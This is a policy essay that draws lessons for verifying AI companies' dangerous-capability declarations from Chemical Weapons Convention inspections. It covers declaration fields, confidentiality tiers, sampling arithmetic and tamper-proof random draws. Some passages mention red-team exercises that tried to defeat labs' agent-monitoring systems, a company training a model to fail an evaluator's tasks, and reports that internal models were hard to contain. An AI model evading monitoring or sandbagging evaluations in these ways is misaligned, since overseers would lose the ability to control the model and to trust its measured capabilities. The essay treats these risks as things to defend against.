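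Inspectors also find faults in the declarations. In 2024 they recommended adding information to the declaration after 108 of 200 industry inspections, and three inspections were at plants that were eligible only because of a declaration error. Despite these faults, inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" about compliance in any of the 200, so the declarations were good enough to lead them to real plants and let them reach a conclusion.

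### What AI companies have to disclose

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act use thresholds similar to tonnage thresholds, but based on the number of calculations used to train a model. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed capable enough to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

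Training computation is easy to define and hard to misreport by a large factor, but it is a poor guide to danger. A chemical threshold applies to a substance with known effects, whereas two models trained with the same amount of computation may differ greatly in how accurately they answer questions about pathogens. Regulators could set lower thresholds for more worrying kinds of model, much as the CWC does for BZ. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models.

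SB 53 requires large developers releasing a new model to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't specifically require the summary to state which checkpoint was tested, what settings were used or which runs were discarded. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) lists the level of detail in companies' safety frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

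SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Unless declarations have fixed fields, this ban may encourage companies to be vague, because a prosecutor could disprove "100 of 500 tasks" by counting but would struggle to disprove "low biological risk".

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a chemical declaration. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report describes the versions of the model and how their safeguards differ, explains why the company considers the risk acceptable, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But the company draws the samples itself, the code has no standard field for discarded runs, and the public may see only a summary.

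The system cards that companies publish often contain more numbers than either set of rules requires, but each company decides what to include and can change the format with every release. Anthropic's September card, for example, gave two different accounts of which snapshot the company had tested. A form with a checkpoint entry beside each score would have exposed the contradiction before publication. Some companies also publish risk reports, which argue more broadly about whether the danger from their models is acceptable. These reports can explain how a company weighed its evidence, but a reader who wants to check a score still needs the settings of the underlying test.

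Even precise numbers can mislead if companies define them differently. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 tasks, Anthropic once reported a score based on 489 of them, while OpenAI used a fixed set of 477. Both companies disclosed this, but their headline percentages measured performance on different sets of tasks. States that trade chemicals also used different rules for mixtures, and took years to agree on common ones. AI companies and evaluators should define terms such as "attempt", "solved" and "safeguards off" before the first declarations.

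### Models that never leave the company

Most of these disclosures begin when a company releases a model, so they leave out some of the most capable models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a company did that, a declaration triggered by release would miss its strongest models.

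SB 53 partly covers this case. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule, and they are not public. The EU AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computation threshold, so notice may be due before training ends. But the Act mainly governs models on the European market, so it may not cover a model used only inside the company.

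Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical has to declare it even if it uses every gram on site. In 2004 member states confirmed that this includes a chemical that exists only briefly between two steps of a process, as long as it is stable enough that the plant could have separated it out. The case for declaring products that stay in-house is at least as strong for AI, because thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and it could do damage through the company's own systems if it escaped control. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

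Companies have two reasonable objections. They save many checkpoints during training, and declaring each one would require too much paperwork. Declaring a much stronger model would also reveal its existence, which is valuable news to competitors and investors. The CWC addresses similar concerns by exempting laboratories that make less than 100 g of a Schedule 1 chemical a year and by keeping the most sensitive figures out of the lists that other governments can request.

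An AI rule could require two filings. When a company finishes training a model above the computation threshold, it would send the evaluator a short confidential notice with an identifier and the approximate amount of computation. Before employees or automated systems began using the model for regular work, the company would file a full confidential declaration, and it would publish the public fields if it released the model. Short-lived experimental checkpoints would need neither. A model can be dangerous during its first tests, before the full declaration is due, but the evaluator would at least know from the notice that the model exists. A company could still hide a model altogether, and catching that would take an investigation.

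### Norbeck's declaration

Norbeck can now replace "poses low biological risk" with a statement an evaluator can check. Norbeck's test has 500 tasks on planning laboratory work with dangerous pathogens.

| Field | Norbeck's entry | Public | Evaluator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint identifier | N4-0914 | All | – |
| Safeguards | Off | On or off | How Norbeck disabled them |
| Test version | Pathogen Planning Test, version 3 | Name, version and number of tasks | The tasks |
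| Tools and attempts | Web search and a program for running code; one attempt per task; $12 of computing per attempt | Tools and attempts; computing cost as a range, $10–50 | Exact cost and settings |
| Scoring rule | An answer must meet every point in the marking guide | The rule | The marking guides |
| Excluded runs | 20, because the tools crashed; Norbeck repeated all 20 | Number and reason | Full records of the 20 runs |
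| Result | 100 of 500 tasks (20%) | Overall score | Score for each task |
| Company's limit | 35% (175 tasks), chosen before the test | The limit and the date Norbeck chose it | The threat scenario behind it |

The identifier and the safeguards entry prevent the kind of confusion found in Anthropic's card. If Norbeck had tested one checkpoint and released another, it would have to list both. An identifier is only a label, though, so showing that it belongs to the model customers are using takes a separate technical check.

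The number of tries allowed per task can determine whether a model stays under the limit. If the model had an independent 20% chance of solving each task on each try, it would solve 36% of them with two tries and exceed Norbeck's limit. The actual rise would probably be smaller, because a model that fails a hard task once is likely to fail it again. But a reader who knows only the score cannot tell whether the model would still be under the limit with more tries.

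Declaring the excluded runs lets outsiders work out how much difference they could make. In the worst case, all 20 discarded runs had succeeded and all 20 repeats failed. Counting the original runs would then have given a score of 120 of 500, or 24%, still well under the limit. Norbeck would have had to discard 75 successful runs to hide a score of 35%. The evaluator can read the crash records to check why the runs were excluded. A reader without access to those records can still see that the exclusions do not change the conclusion, provided Norbeck reported their number truthfully.

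Only the computing cost appears as a range. The exact figure could help a competitor estimate how cheaply Norbeck runs its model, while the range still shows whether Norbeck spent enough to give the model a serious chance at the test. The overall score has little commercial value, so Norbeck should publish it exactly. If Norbeck used a range instead, one end would have to be 35%, just as one of the Schedule 3 ranges ends at the threshold for inspection. Even then, a range of 10–35% would make a model that scored 34% look the same as one that scored 11%.

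The form also needs an entry for every other test that Norbeck's safety framework calls for, including those it skipped. Countries with nothing to report under the CWC can file a "nil" declaration. An entry marked "not run", with a reason, would similarly remove doubt about whether Norbeck skipped a test or withheld a bad result.

Norbeck would have to correct the form whenever it found an error or changed the model in a way that might affect the score. Under the CWC, a state replaces the whole page, preferably underlining the changes so that inspectors can see them at once. But when the OPCW asks a state to clarify a declaration, the state has 90 days to give a first reply. An AI company could release a model and replace it within that time, so an evaluator would need answers within days, and before release if the question concerned the checkpoint or the result.

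## Agreeing the confidentiality rules before access begins

Several entries on Norbeck's form are for the evaluator only, including the test tasks and the threat scenario behind the company's limit. Before handing them over, Norbeck will want to know who will read them, where the evaluator will keep them and what will happen if they leak. The evaluator needs the same answers about its own unpublished questions. Both should settle these points in writing before anyone gets access, because an argument halfway through a test could delay the results until after the model's release.

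The members of the CWC agreed most of their confidentiality rules in advance. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) contains the principles. The OPCW (2017) sets out the details in its Policy on Confidentiality, which member states first adopted in May 1997.

### How the OPCW controls what its staff learn

Inspectors may request only the information they need for their task. If they find sensitive information unrelated to compliance, they may not record it or share it, even with their own team. Information can also leave a plant by accident, for example as chemical residue on clothing. Inspectors may therefore have to change clothes, clean their equipment or, as a last resort, leave it behind.

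The OPCW sorts the confidential information it keeps into three levels.

| Level | Harm a leak could cause | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a company, a country or the treaty | Routine confidential letters; general reports on inspection results |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports; facility agreements; unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis; process diagrams; site photographs; customer lists |

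The government that supplies information chooses its confidentiality level, and the OPCW cannot change that level without the government's written consent. OPCW staff give a provisional level to the documents they write, and the director-general or a delegate makes the final decision. If inspectors see sensitive information that nobody has marked, they must treat it as Highly Protected unless the host government decides otherwise.

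A host might mark everything as highly sensitive, but the policy limits the harm by treating sensitivity and relevance separately. The host decides how carefully inspectors must handle a document, but it may not use the label to conceal a violation. If the inspectors still think a fact is relevant after discussing it with the host, the host cannot keep it out of their preliminary findings. An AI company should likewise be able to label its documents as sensitive without being able to decide which facts are relevant.

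Each OPCW job's written description specifies what confidential information its holder needs, and staff are not entitled to see more just because they are senior. They also need written permission, case by case, to see Highly Protected material. The OPCW records who has had access to confidential information and when, and it gives a government at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about its country. Where possible, staff file information about a plant under a code, so that someone who stole a document might not know which company it described.

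Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The annex also forbids former staff from disclosing confidential information, and sets no end date for this duty. Many AI secrets, such as a release date, would lose their commercial value within five years. But a method of getting dangerous help from a model could still be harmful after that, so an evaluator's duty to protect it should not expire.

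### Facility agreements

The OPCW and the host government can use a facility agreement to set out how inspectors will work at one site, since general rules cannot specify which rooms to enter at a particular plant. The agreement covers the areas inspectors may enter, the records they may see, the instruments they may use, and how they will take and analyse samples. It also specifies which papers stay at the plant. Process diagrams and similar documents are usually kept locked up there, and inspectors read them during the visit.

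The first inspection often comes before the agreement. For a Schedule 2 site, the Verification Annex gives the two sides up to 90 days after the initial inspection to reach an agreement, unless they both decide they don't need one. Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants have one only if the host government asks. This order suits a chemical plant, because inspectors have to see the site before they can write sensible rules for it. It would be riskier at an AI company, where an evaluator with too much access could expose the weights on the first day.

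An AI company and its evaluator could write a similar agreement covering which systems the evaluator may use, which tests it may run and where each kind of data will stay. They could reuse most of it for each new model and revise only what had changed.

### What happens after a breach

The OPCW counts any unauthorised disclosure as a breach of confidentiality, regardless of motive or harm. Staff also violate their obligations if they ignore the handling rules and create a clear risk of disclosure, even if nothing is disclosed.

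The OPCW's director-general must investigate whenever a member state alleges a breach, and can suspend a suspect in the meantime. The people directly involved receive a full report, and any member state can ask for a version without the confidential details. If the investigation is unfinished after three months, the director-general should send a progress report. Current staff face disciplinary action, while former staff can lose financial entitlements or the chance to work at the OPCW again. In serious cases the director-general can also lift a person's immunity so a national court can try them. The OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff.

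Under this arrangement, the director-general investigates an organisation that he or she runs. A government dissatisfied with the result can turn to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality, usually called the Confidentiality Commission. Its 20 members serve in a personal capacity and may not hold another OPCW post or have financial ties to the organisation. They try mediation first, and their recommendations are not binding unless two states in dispute have agreed to arbitration. According to the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997), the members wanted the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague to run the Commission's registry, because using the OPCW's own lawyers could look like a conflict of interest.

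A company cannot bring a case to the Commission itself, so it has to persuade its government to complain, as it must when it objects to an inspector.

### The record since 1997

The Commission appears never to have settled a real dispute. The OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had asked the Commission to settle one since its creation in 1997. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, described plans for the members to practise on a mock case and said they were well equipped to act "if called upon". The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) mentions the Commission's latest annual report and three new members, but no dispute. The evidence since 2016 is thinner because the OPCW's public *Confidentiality Commission* page lists meeting reports only from 1997 and 1998.

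No company is publicly known to have shown that it lost a trade secret through the OPCW either. This fits the Office of Technology Assessment's prediction that inspections would add little to the existing threat of espionage. But a company may never find out how a rival caught up. Even if it suspected an inspector, it would need its government's help to complain and could not recover its losses from the OPCW, so some losses might never have led to a case.

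The OPCW's best-known security failures involved political investigations. In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers parked beside its headquarters in The Hague with Wi-Fi interception equipment in the boot of their car. Dutch intelligence officers caught them before they got in, and the Netherlands expelled them. Russia denied that they were spying. At the time, the OPCW was working on the nerve-agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, and on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, and those files were the likely target. A successful break-in could still have threatened company data, although the OPCW keeps confidential information on a separate classified network. Member states have set up a special fund for cybersecurity and building security.

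A year later, documents leaked from inside the OPCW. In March 2019 it had reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma. In May an internal assessment by an OPCW inspector, Ian Henderson, appeared online. Henderson argued that someone had more likely placed two gas cylinders at the scene by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which cast doubt on the case against the Syrian air force. Later that year WikiLeaks published more internal documents, including an email in which another inspector complained that a draft report misrepresented the evidence.

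The OPCW's inquiry concluded in February 2020 that both men, who had left the organisation by then, had breached their duty of confidentiality. It said Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and found that the second inspector had left before most of the analysis was done. Their supporters, including former director-general José Bustani, replied that the inquiry had attacked the inspectors' standing without answering their scientific objections. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team examined the competing explanations and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Some of the critics rejected that finding too.

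The Douma leak exposed emails, drafts and a disagreement among staff, but no company secrets. The policy's definition of a breach makes no exception for an employee who believes that managers have suppressed evidence. Under similar terms, an AI evaluator who leaked a suppressed safety finding would be in the same position as one who sold a trade secret. The agreement should therefore give dissenting evaluators a legitimate way to record their objections, such as a signed minority opinion in the report.

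### Why AI evaluators are targets

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may know about it, use it or read its answers. They give it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. New employees practise handling awkward questions in mock conversations.

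METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes bets on public prediction markets and calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms. METR warns staff against confirming that it does not have access to something. If they deny having access to one model and then decline to comment on another, a listener can guess that METR has access to the second.

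The codenames and access limits resemble the OPCW's practice. But METR wrote its own rules, whereas governments negotiated the OPCW's and can demand an investigation under them. For METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), an independent auditor examined the security of its evaluation platform. SOC 2 is a common standard for such audits, and a Type 1 report assesses the design of a firm's controls on one date, not how well they work over time.

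In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. The first, in March, began on a researcher's personal cloud server, where the researcher was running AI agents through an app that AI had largely written. A bug in the app silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets a program use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits on public models. METR was slow to notice partly because its own tests use so much computing, and partly because the developer had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill or spending limit to alert it.

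In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They probed METR's public websites and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins. During the same period, METR accidentally left a database open to anyone who found a bug in its public transcript viewer. The database should have held only material from public models, but it also contained some sensitive material from other models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

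METR believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident. Under the OPCW's definitions, the misplaced data in May would probably still count as a violation, because it created a clear risk. METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems and hired a security lead.

A small evaluator is an attractive target because it may hold several companies' secrets but lack the security staff that each of them has. METR's *Updates* page lists a three-week attempt by an employee to defeat Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, published in March 2026. It also lists a similar exercise at OpenAI in October with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new weaknesses. Anyone who stole an evaluator's notes from two such projects could learn how to evade monitoring at two rival companies.

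Evaluators may also hold keys to unreleased models or to models without safeguards. A thief with such a key could not copy the weights, but could use the model until someone cancelled the key. Three weeks of undetected use, as in March, would be far more serious with a model that would help with a biological weapon. These keys should therefore expire quickly and stop working above a set level of use.

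### What company laptops solve and what they cost

A company can reduce these risks by requiring evaluators to read its secrets only on laptops it supplies. Its security team can update the machines, block copying and wipe them when the job ends. The files never reach the evaluator's systems, where a mistake could mix them with another company's data. If the sensitive material in METR's database had stayed on the AI companies' machines, the bug in May could not have exposed it.

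A company that manages an evaluator's laptop can usually see what the evaluator does on it. The company could read unpublished questions, track which problems the evaluator is pursuing and see criticism before the evaluator has finished checking it. An employee with a safety concern might be afraid to write to an evaluator who uses such a laptop. The company could also lock the laptop during a dispute, leaving the evaluator without the evidence for its findings.

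Evaluators can avoid most of this by using two machines. They would read company secrets on the company's laptop and keep their questions, drafts and correspondence on their own machine. To preserve the evidence, the two sides could store a copy of the records behind each finding at the company, encrypted so that neither could open it alone. Evaluators would lose time switching between machines and could not use all their usual software on the company's data. The arrangement is worth this inconvenience when they need to read training methods or customer conversations, but it is unnecessary for ordinary test scores.

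### Norbeck's confidentiality agreement

Norbeck and its evaluator could adapt the OPCW's three levels as follows. "Evaluation team" means the people the evaluator has named for this job.

| Secret | Level | Who may see it | Where | In what form | May notes leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Highly Protected | Authorised Norbeck staff only | Norbeck's servers | The evaluator can question the model but cannot open its files | No |
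| Architecture and training methods | Highly Protected | Two named evaluators, if a test depends on them | Norbeck's office | Documents on a Norbeck laptop | Conclusions only |
| Hazardous findings | Highly Protected | Named specialists on both sides | A secure room at Norbeck | Full records on a computer with no internet connection | Severity and task number, without the method |
| Customer conversations | Highly Protected | Two named evaluators | Norbeck's office | A random sample with identifying details removed | Totals and categories, but no quotations |
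| Evaluator's unpublished questions | Highly Protected | Evaluation team only | Evaluator's systems | Full text; Norbeck may not log the questions during the test | Yes, with the evaluator; Norbeck keeps no copy |
| Unreleased model's existence and release date | Protected | Evaluation team | Evaluator's restricted systems | Under a codename | Yes, under the codename |
| Ordinary test records | Protected | Evaluation team and Norbeck's testers | Evaluator's restricted systems | Scores and settings, plus answers that contain nothing hazardous | Yes |
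| Evaluator's draft findings | Restricted | Evaluation team, then Norbeck for a check of the facts | Evaluator's own laptops | Text without material from the Highly Protected rows | Yes |

The row on unpublished questions departs from the practice in chemical inspections. Information that the host considers confidential may leave a chemical plant only if the host consents or has received a copy. Norbeck could reasonably demand copies of notes about its own secrets, but the same rule would also give it the evaluator's test. A ban on logging also depends on Norbeck keeping its word, because the questions have to be sent to a model on its servers. Secure enclaves, which use encryption to hide data even from the machine's operator, could reduce that dependence.

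If Norbeck's evaluator also works for a competitor, the agreement should bar the two named people who read about Norbeck's training methods from advising that competitor for an agreed period. A small evaluator may struggle to spare them, which is another reason to show such material only when a test depends on it.

If either side discovers a leak, it should tell the other within a day. The evaluator may need to cancel its keys, and Norbeck may need to fix a weakness before someone exploits it. The same deadline should apply if Norbeck finds it has logged the evaluator's questions by mistake, because the evaluator would have to replace those questions before testing Norbeck's next model.

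Norbeck and the evaluator will probably still disagree about whether some records are relevant. They could name an outside arbitrator in advance and give that person a week to decide, since the OPCW's timetable would be far too slow for a model release. If Norbeck still refused to show a record, the evaluator could report the refusal and the question it left unanswered, without revealing anything secret.

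## Deciding what to inspect and how much to sample

Once Norbeck and its evaluator have signed the confidentiality agreement, the evaluator can start work, but it probably cannot check everything. Norbeck's test left 520 run records, including 20 from runs that crashed, and a biologist might need half an hour to grade each answer properly. The evaluator has to choose which records to read and how much of the test to repeat, then judge how much confidence the results justify. The OPCW has the same problem on a larger scale, since about 5,000 chemical sites are open to inspection and it makes about 200 visits a year.

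### How the OPCW chooses plants

Member states set the number of industry inspections in the OPCW's budget. The number was 241 a year from 2015 to 2019. The OPCW carried out only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and was back up to 200 by 2024. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 inspections in 39 countries in 2025. In November 2025 the OPCW (2025) approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027.

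India pressed for the return to 241 in its *Agenda Item 13* (2025), and Britain supported it in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). But the director-general warned in March 2026 that even that year's smaller plan might not be feasible, because of rising travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries.

| Class | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Share visited per year | Average gap between visits at that rate |
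|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 21% | 5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 2.7% | 37 years |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 130 | 2.9% | 34 years |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 3.9% | 25 years |

The OPCW inspects Schedule 1 sites most often, although less often than it used to. In 2002 it inspected each one once or twice a year, according to Manley, even though most were laboratories that could make only a few grams. It decides how often to inspect Schedule 2 sites by assessing the risk of the chemicals and what the plant can do with them. Manley expected most of these sites to receive up to three inspections in ten years, and the 2025 rate works out at about two in ten years.

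A computer selects the Schedule 3 sites and the other chemical production facilities in a weighted random draw. For the other facilities, the treaty itself requires random selection. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) introduced the current method, which has three steps:

1. The OPCW gives each site a relevance score based mainly on its declaration. OPCW slides from 2015 give the formula. It takes the number of relevant plants on the site, raised to the power 1.5, and multiplies it by factors for the amount produced, the type of product, any use of phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and earlier inspections.
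2. Within each country, the OPCW ranks the sites it has never inspected and divides them into thirds. The top thirds from all countries form Pool A, the middle thirds Pool B and the bottom thirds Pool C. Sites it has already inspected go into Pool D.
3. The computer draws sites from each pool. In 2015, 20% of the visits went to Pool D. Of the rest, 85% went to Pool A, 10% to Pool B and 5% to Pool C.

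Even a site with a very low score therefore has some chance of a visit, so its owner cannot rely on being left alone.

### The chance that one plant receives a visit

If the OPCW gave all 4,441 of the other chemical production facilities an equal chance of inspection, 130 visits a year would give each site a 2.9% chance per year. The chance of avoiding a visit in ten separate annual draws would be 0.971^10, or about 74%, so each site would have about a 26% chance of at least one visit in a decade.

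Weighting shifts some of that chance to sites with higher scores. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), high-scoring sites made up 22% of the facilities open to inspection but 40% of the visits planned for 2022. If the same proportions held for the 130 visits of 2025, a high-scoring site would have had a 5.3% chance of inspection that year, and any other site 2.3%. Over ten years at these rates, the chance of at least one inspection would be about 42% for a high-scoring site and 20% for any other.

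A site's chance of inspection also depends on its country, because the treaty limits how many Schedule 3 and other facilities the OPCW can inspect in one country each year. The limit is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites in those classes, up to a maximum of 20, which applies from 340 sites. In a country with 1,000 sites, the average site would have at most a 2% chance of inspection per year, or 18% over ten years, however large or sophisticated the country's industry was. Once the OPCW has used up a country's limit for the year, it moves the remaining visits to other countries.

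### Do the visits match the risk?

In *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, legal researcher Bertha (2021) argues for more inspections of "other chemical production facilities." Bertha explains that many are small plants that can switch between products, which makes them easier to convert to weapons production. These facilities are also spreading to more countries.

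More visits would help only slightly. If the OPCW returned to 241 inspections and gave all 41 extra visits to these facilities, the average site's chance of being inspected within ten years would rise from 26% to about 32%. A high-scoring site already has a better chance than that, so choosing sites well may matter more than adding visits.

The OPCW's figures suggest that it could choose sites better. A site's score largely determines which pool it enters, but has little effect on whether the computer then picks it from that pool. In 2022, the lowest-scoring sites made up 14% of Pool A but received 25% of its planned visits. Such sites can enter Pool A because every country contributes the top-scoring third of its sites, even if all of them are of little concern.

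The score may also miss some of the plants that worry Bertha. Doubling the number of plants on a site nearly triples its score, which favours large complexes over small, flexible plants. The other factors may partly correct for this. The score is hard to test against real violations, because the 2024 inspections raised no doubts about compliance.

Member states also want the OPCW to spread its visits around. The 2022 plan covered 42 of the 79 countries with sites open to inspection, or 53%, above the member states' minimum of 50% but below the 60% they preferred. Some governments have complained about repeat visits to the same plants, and since 2019 the OPCW has made quick repeats less likely. But three-quarters of these countries have almost no uninspected sites left. Before long, most of the sites still awaiting a first visit will be in four or five countries, where the national limits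 slow inspections.

An AI evaluator can weight its sample more heavily towards the records that matter most than the OPCW can, because it doesn't need to treat countries fairly. It should still give every record some chance of selection, as the OPCW does with Pool C. Otherwise the company could work out which records nobody will read.

### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of a company's records is false, and the evaluator picks records at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a true record. If the evaluator makes *n* checks, the probability that all of them land on true records is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore:

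1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are false, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 5% are false, 59 checks are enough. Dividing three by the fraction of false records gives a quick estimate of these numbers, 300 and 60.

| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one with five checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5% |
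| 5% | 59 | 23% |
| 15% | 19 | 56% |

The last column is relevant because the EU's Code of Practice asks companies for at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show a regulator what the test looked like, but they are a weak check for false records, even if the company draws the samples honestly.

The formula assumes that the total number of records is very large and that the evaluator recognises every false record they check. With only 500 records, each check noticeably reduces the number left, so detecting a 1% rate of false records would take 225 checks rather than 299. If the evaluator would notice only half of the false records they check, detecting the same rate in a large set would take 598 checks.

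By the same arithmetic, random inspections are much better at detecting cheating at many sites than at just one. If 1% of the other chemical production facilities, or about 44 sites, were breaking the rules, 130 random visits in a year would have about a 73% chance of reaching at least one of them. If only one site were breaking the rules, the chance would be 2.9%.

The sample size for Norbeck should depend on how much falsification would change the conclusion. Norbeck declared 100 successes among 500 results, and its limit is 175. If the true score had reached that limit, Norbeck would have had to record at least 75 successes as failures, which is 15% of all results. Checking 19 results at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Any hidden successes must be among the 400 recorded failures, so an evaluator who sampled only those would need just 15 checks for the same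 chance.

Finding five false records would take far more work, and they would move the score by only one percentage point. They might still be worth looking for, because even a few deliberately falsified scores would be a reason to distrust the rest of the declaration. The evaluator could check 60 recorded failures and a smaller number of successes, and read all 20 records of the crashed runs.

### What a re-run can show

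Even if the records are accurate, Norbeck might have set up the test badly, so the evaluator writes 200 new tasks of the same kind and runs the model on them with the declared settings. The model solves 60 of them, or 30%, compared with the 20% that Norbeck declared.

Some of the difference could be due to chance. A score's standard error measures how much it typically varies by chance from one set of tasks to another. If the model's true success rate were 20%, the standard error on 200 tasks would be the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200, or about 2.8 percentage points. The evaluator's result is 10 points, or about 3.5 standard errors, above the declared figure. Chance alone would produce a score that high less than once in a thousand tries.

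This calculation treats 20% as exact, but Norbeck's 500 tasks were also a sample of the possible tasks. Allowing for chance in both scores reduces the gap to about 2.8 standard errors. A gap that large in either direction would still occur by chance only about once in 200 tries, so the evaluator can reject the declared figure as a measure of the model's performance on tasks like these.

It is harder to determine whether the model has crossed Norbeck's limit of 35%. At a score of 30%, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 36%. The true rate could therefore be slightly above the limit or well below it. A model with a true rate of exactly 35% would score 30% or less on this test about 8% of the time. The evaluator has shown that Norbeck's figure is too low, but not that the model is over the limit.

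More tasks would narrow the interval. If the score stayed at exactly 30%, the evaluator would need 323 tasks to exclude the 35% limit. But the score would probably change a little, so the evaluator would need about 700 tasks to have an 80% chance of excluding the limit when the true rate is 30%.

If there is no time for that, the outcome depends on whether the evaluator must show that Norbeck's model is over the limit or Norbeck must show that it is under. For a test of biological danger, the company should have to show that the whole interval is below the limit. Norbeck's original result, with an interval of about 16% to 24%, would have passed easily, but the evaluator's result does not. The two sides should agree on this rule before the test, when neither knows which rule would help it.

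The tasks also have to differ substantially. If the evaluator had written 20 tasks and made ten near-identical versions of each, the model would in effect have answered only about 20 questions. The interval would then run from roughly 10% to 50%, and the re-run would be inconclusive.

A real difference between the scores doesn't prove that Norbeck cheated. The new tasks may be easier. The model may also have learned during safety training to refuse Norbeck's tasks but not the new ones, in which case the old score was accurate but misleading. The evaluator can check for a faulty original run by also rerunning a random selection of Norbeck's tasks. If the model again solves about 20% of them, the difference comes from the tasks. If it solves about 30%, Norbeck needs to explain its settings, scoring or choice of checkpoint.

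### What random sampling misses

An evaluator can only sample from the records it knows about. Norbeck's staff might have tried the model informally, seen it give dangerous help and never logged the session. Even checking all 520 declared runs would not reveal this. Computing bills offer a partial check. At $12 per attempt, 520 runs should have cost about $6,200, so a bill for twice as much would suggest that Norbeck had left something out. The OPCW has the same limitation, since its random draw includes only declared sites, and undeclared activity calls for an investigation instead.

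A company can also keep accurate records of a badly chosen test. If Norbeck had tried five pathogen tests and declared only the one with the most reassuring score, every record the evaluator checked would be accurate. The evaluator should therefore see the list of planned tests before Norbeck runs any of them, and should choose some of the tests itself.

Sampling also fails if the company knows the selection in advance. Norbeck could correct the 60 records the evaluator was going to read and leave the others false. If it knew the fresh tasks, it could train the model to fail them. The formula gives the right answer only if Norbeck cannot treat the sampled records differently from the rest.

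### Who draws the random numbers, and when

The OPCW's staff draw the sites themselves, so neither governments nor companies can steer the selection. They drew the 2022 sites on 5 November 2021, but the treaty requires only 120 hours' notice before a visit to one of the other chemical production facilities. In five days, a company may be able to clean some equipment but could hardly rebuild a plant. An AI company could alter digital records in seconds, so an evaluator should have it lock its records before anyone draws a sample.

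Norbeck could do this with digital fingerprints, which are short codes that a program calculates from files and that change if anyone alters the files. Norbeck would number its 520 records and send the evaluator a fingerprint of each one by noon on an agreed day. That evening, both sides would feed the winning numbers from a public lottery into a program they had chosen beforehand, which would list the records to check. Neither side could have predicted or influenced the list. When Norbeck handed over those records, the evaluator would recalculate their fingerprints to confirm that nothing had changed since noon. The evaluator would still have to check whether the records were true when Norbeck fingerprinted them, because fingerprints only reveal later changes.

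The same draw could protect Norbeck from an evaluator that picked tasks to make the model look dangerous. The evaluator would write 1,000 tasks, send Norbeck their fingerprints, and then use the lottery numbers to select 200. Norbeck would learn that the test included, say, task 417, but not its contents. If Norbeck later suspected that the evaluator had substituted other tasks, the arbitrator named in the confidentiality agreement could check the tasks against their fingerprints without showing the tasks to Norbeck.

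The two sides should also fix the number of tasks before the draw. Suppose an evaluator ran up to 200 tasks, checked the results after every 50, and stopped as soon as the difference seemed statistically significant. It would have four chances to be misled by luck, and with the usual 5% standard, its overall risk of a false alarm would rise to about 13%.

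## Conducting the visit under managed access

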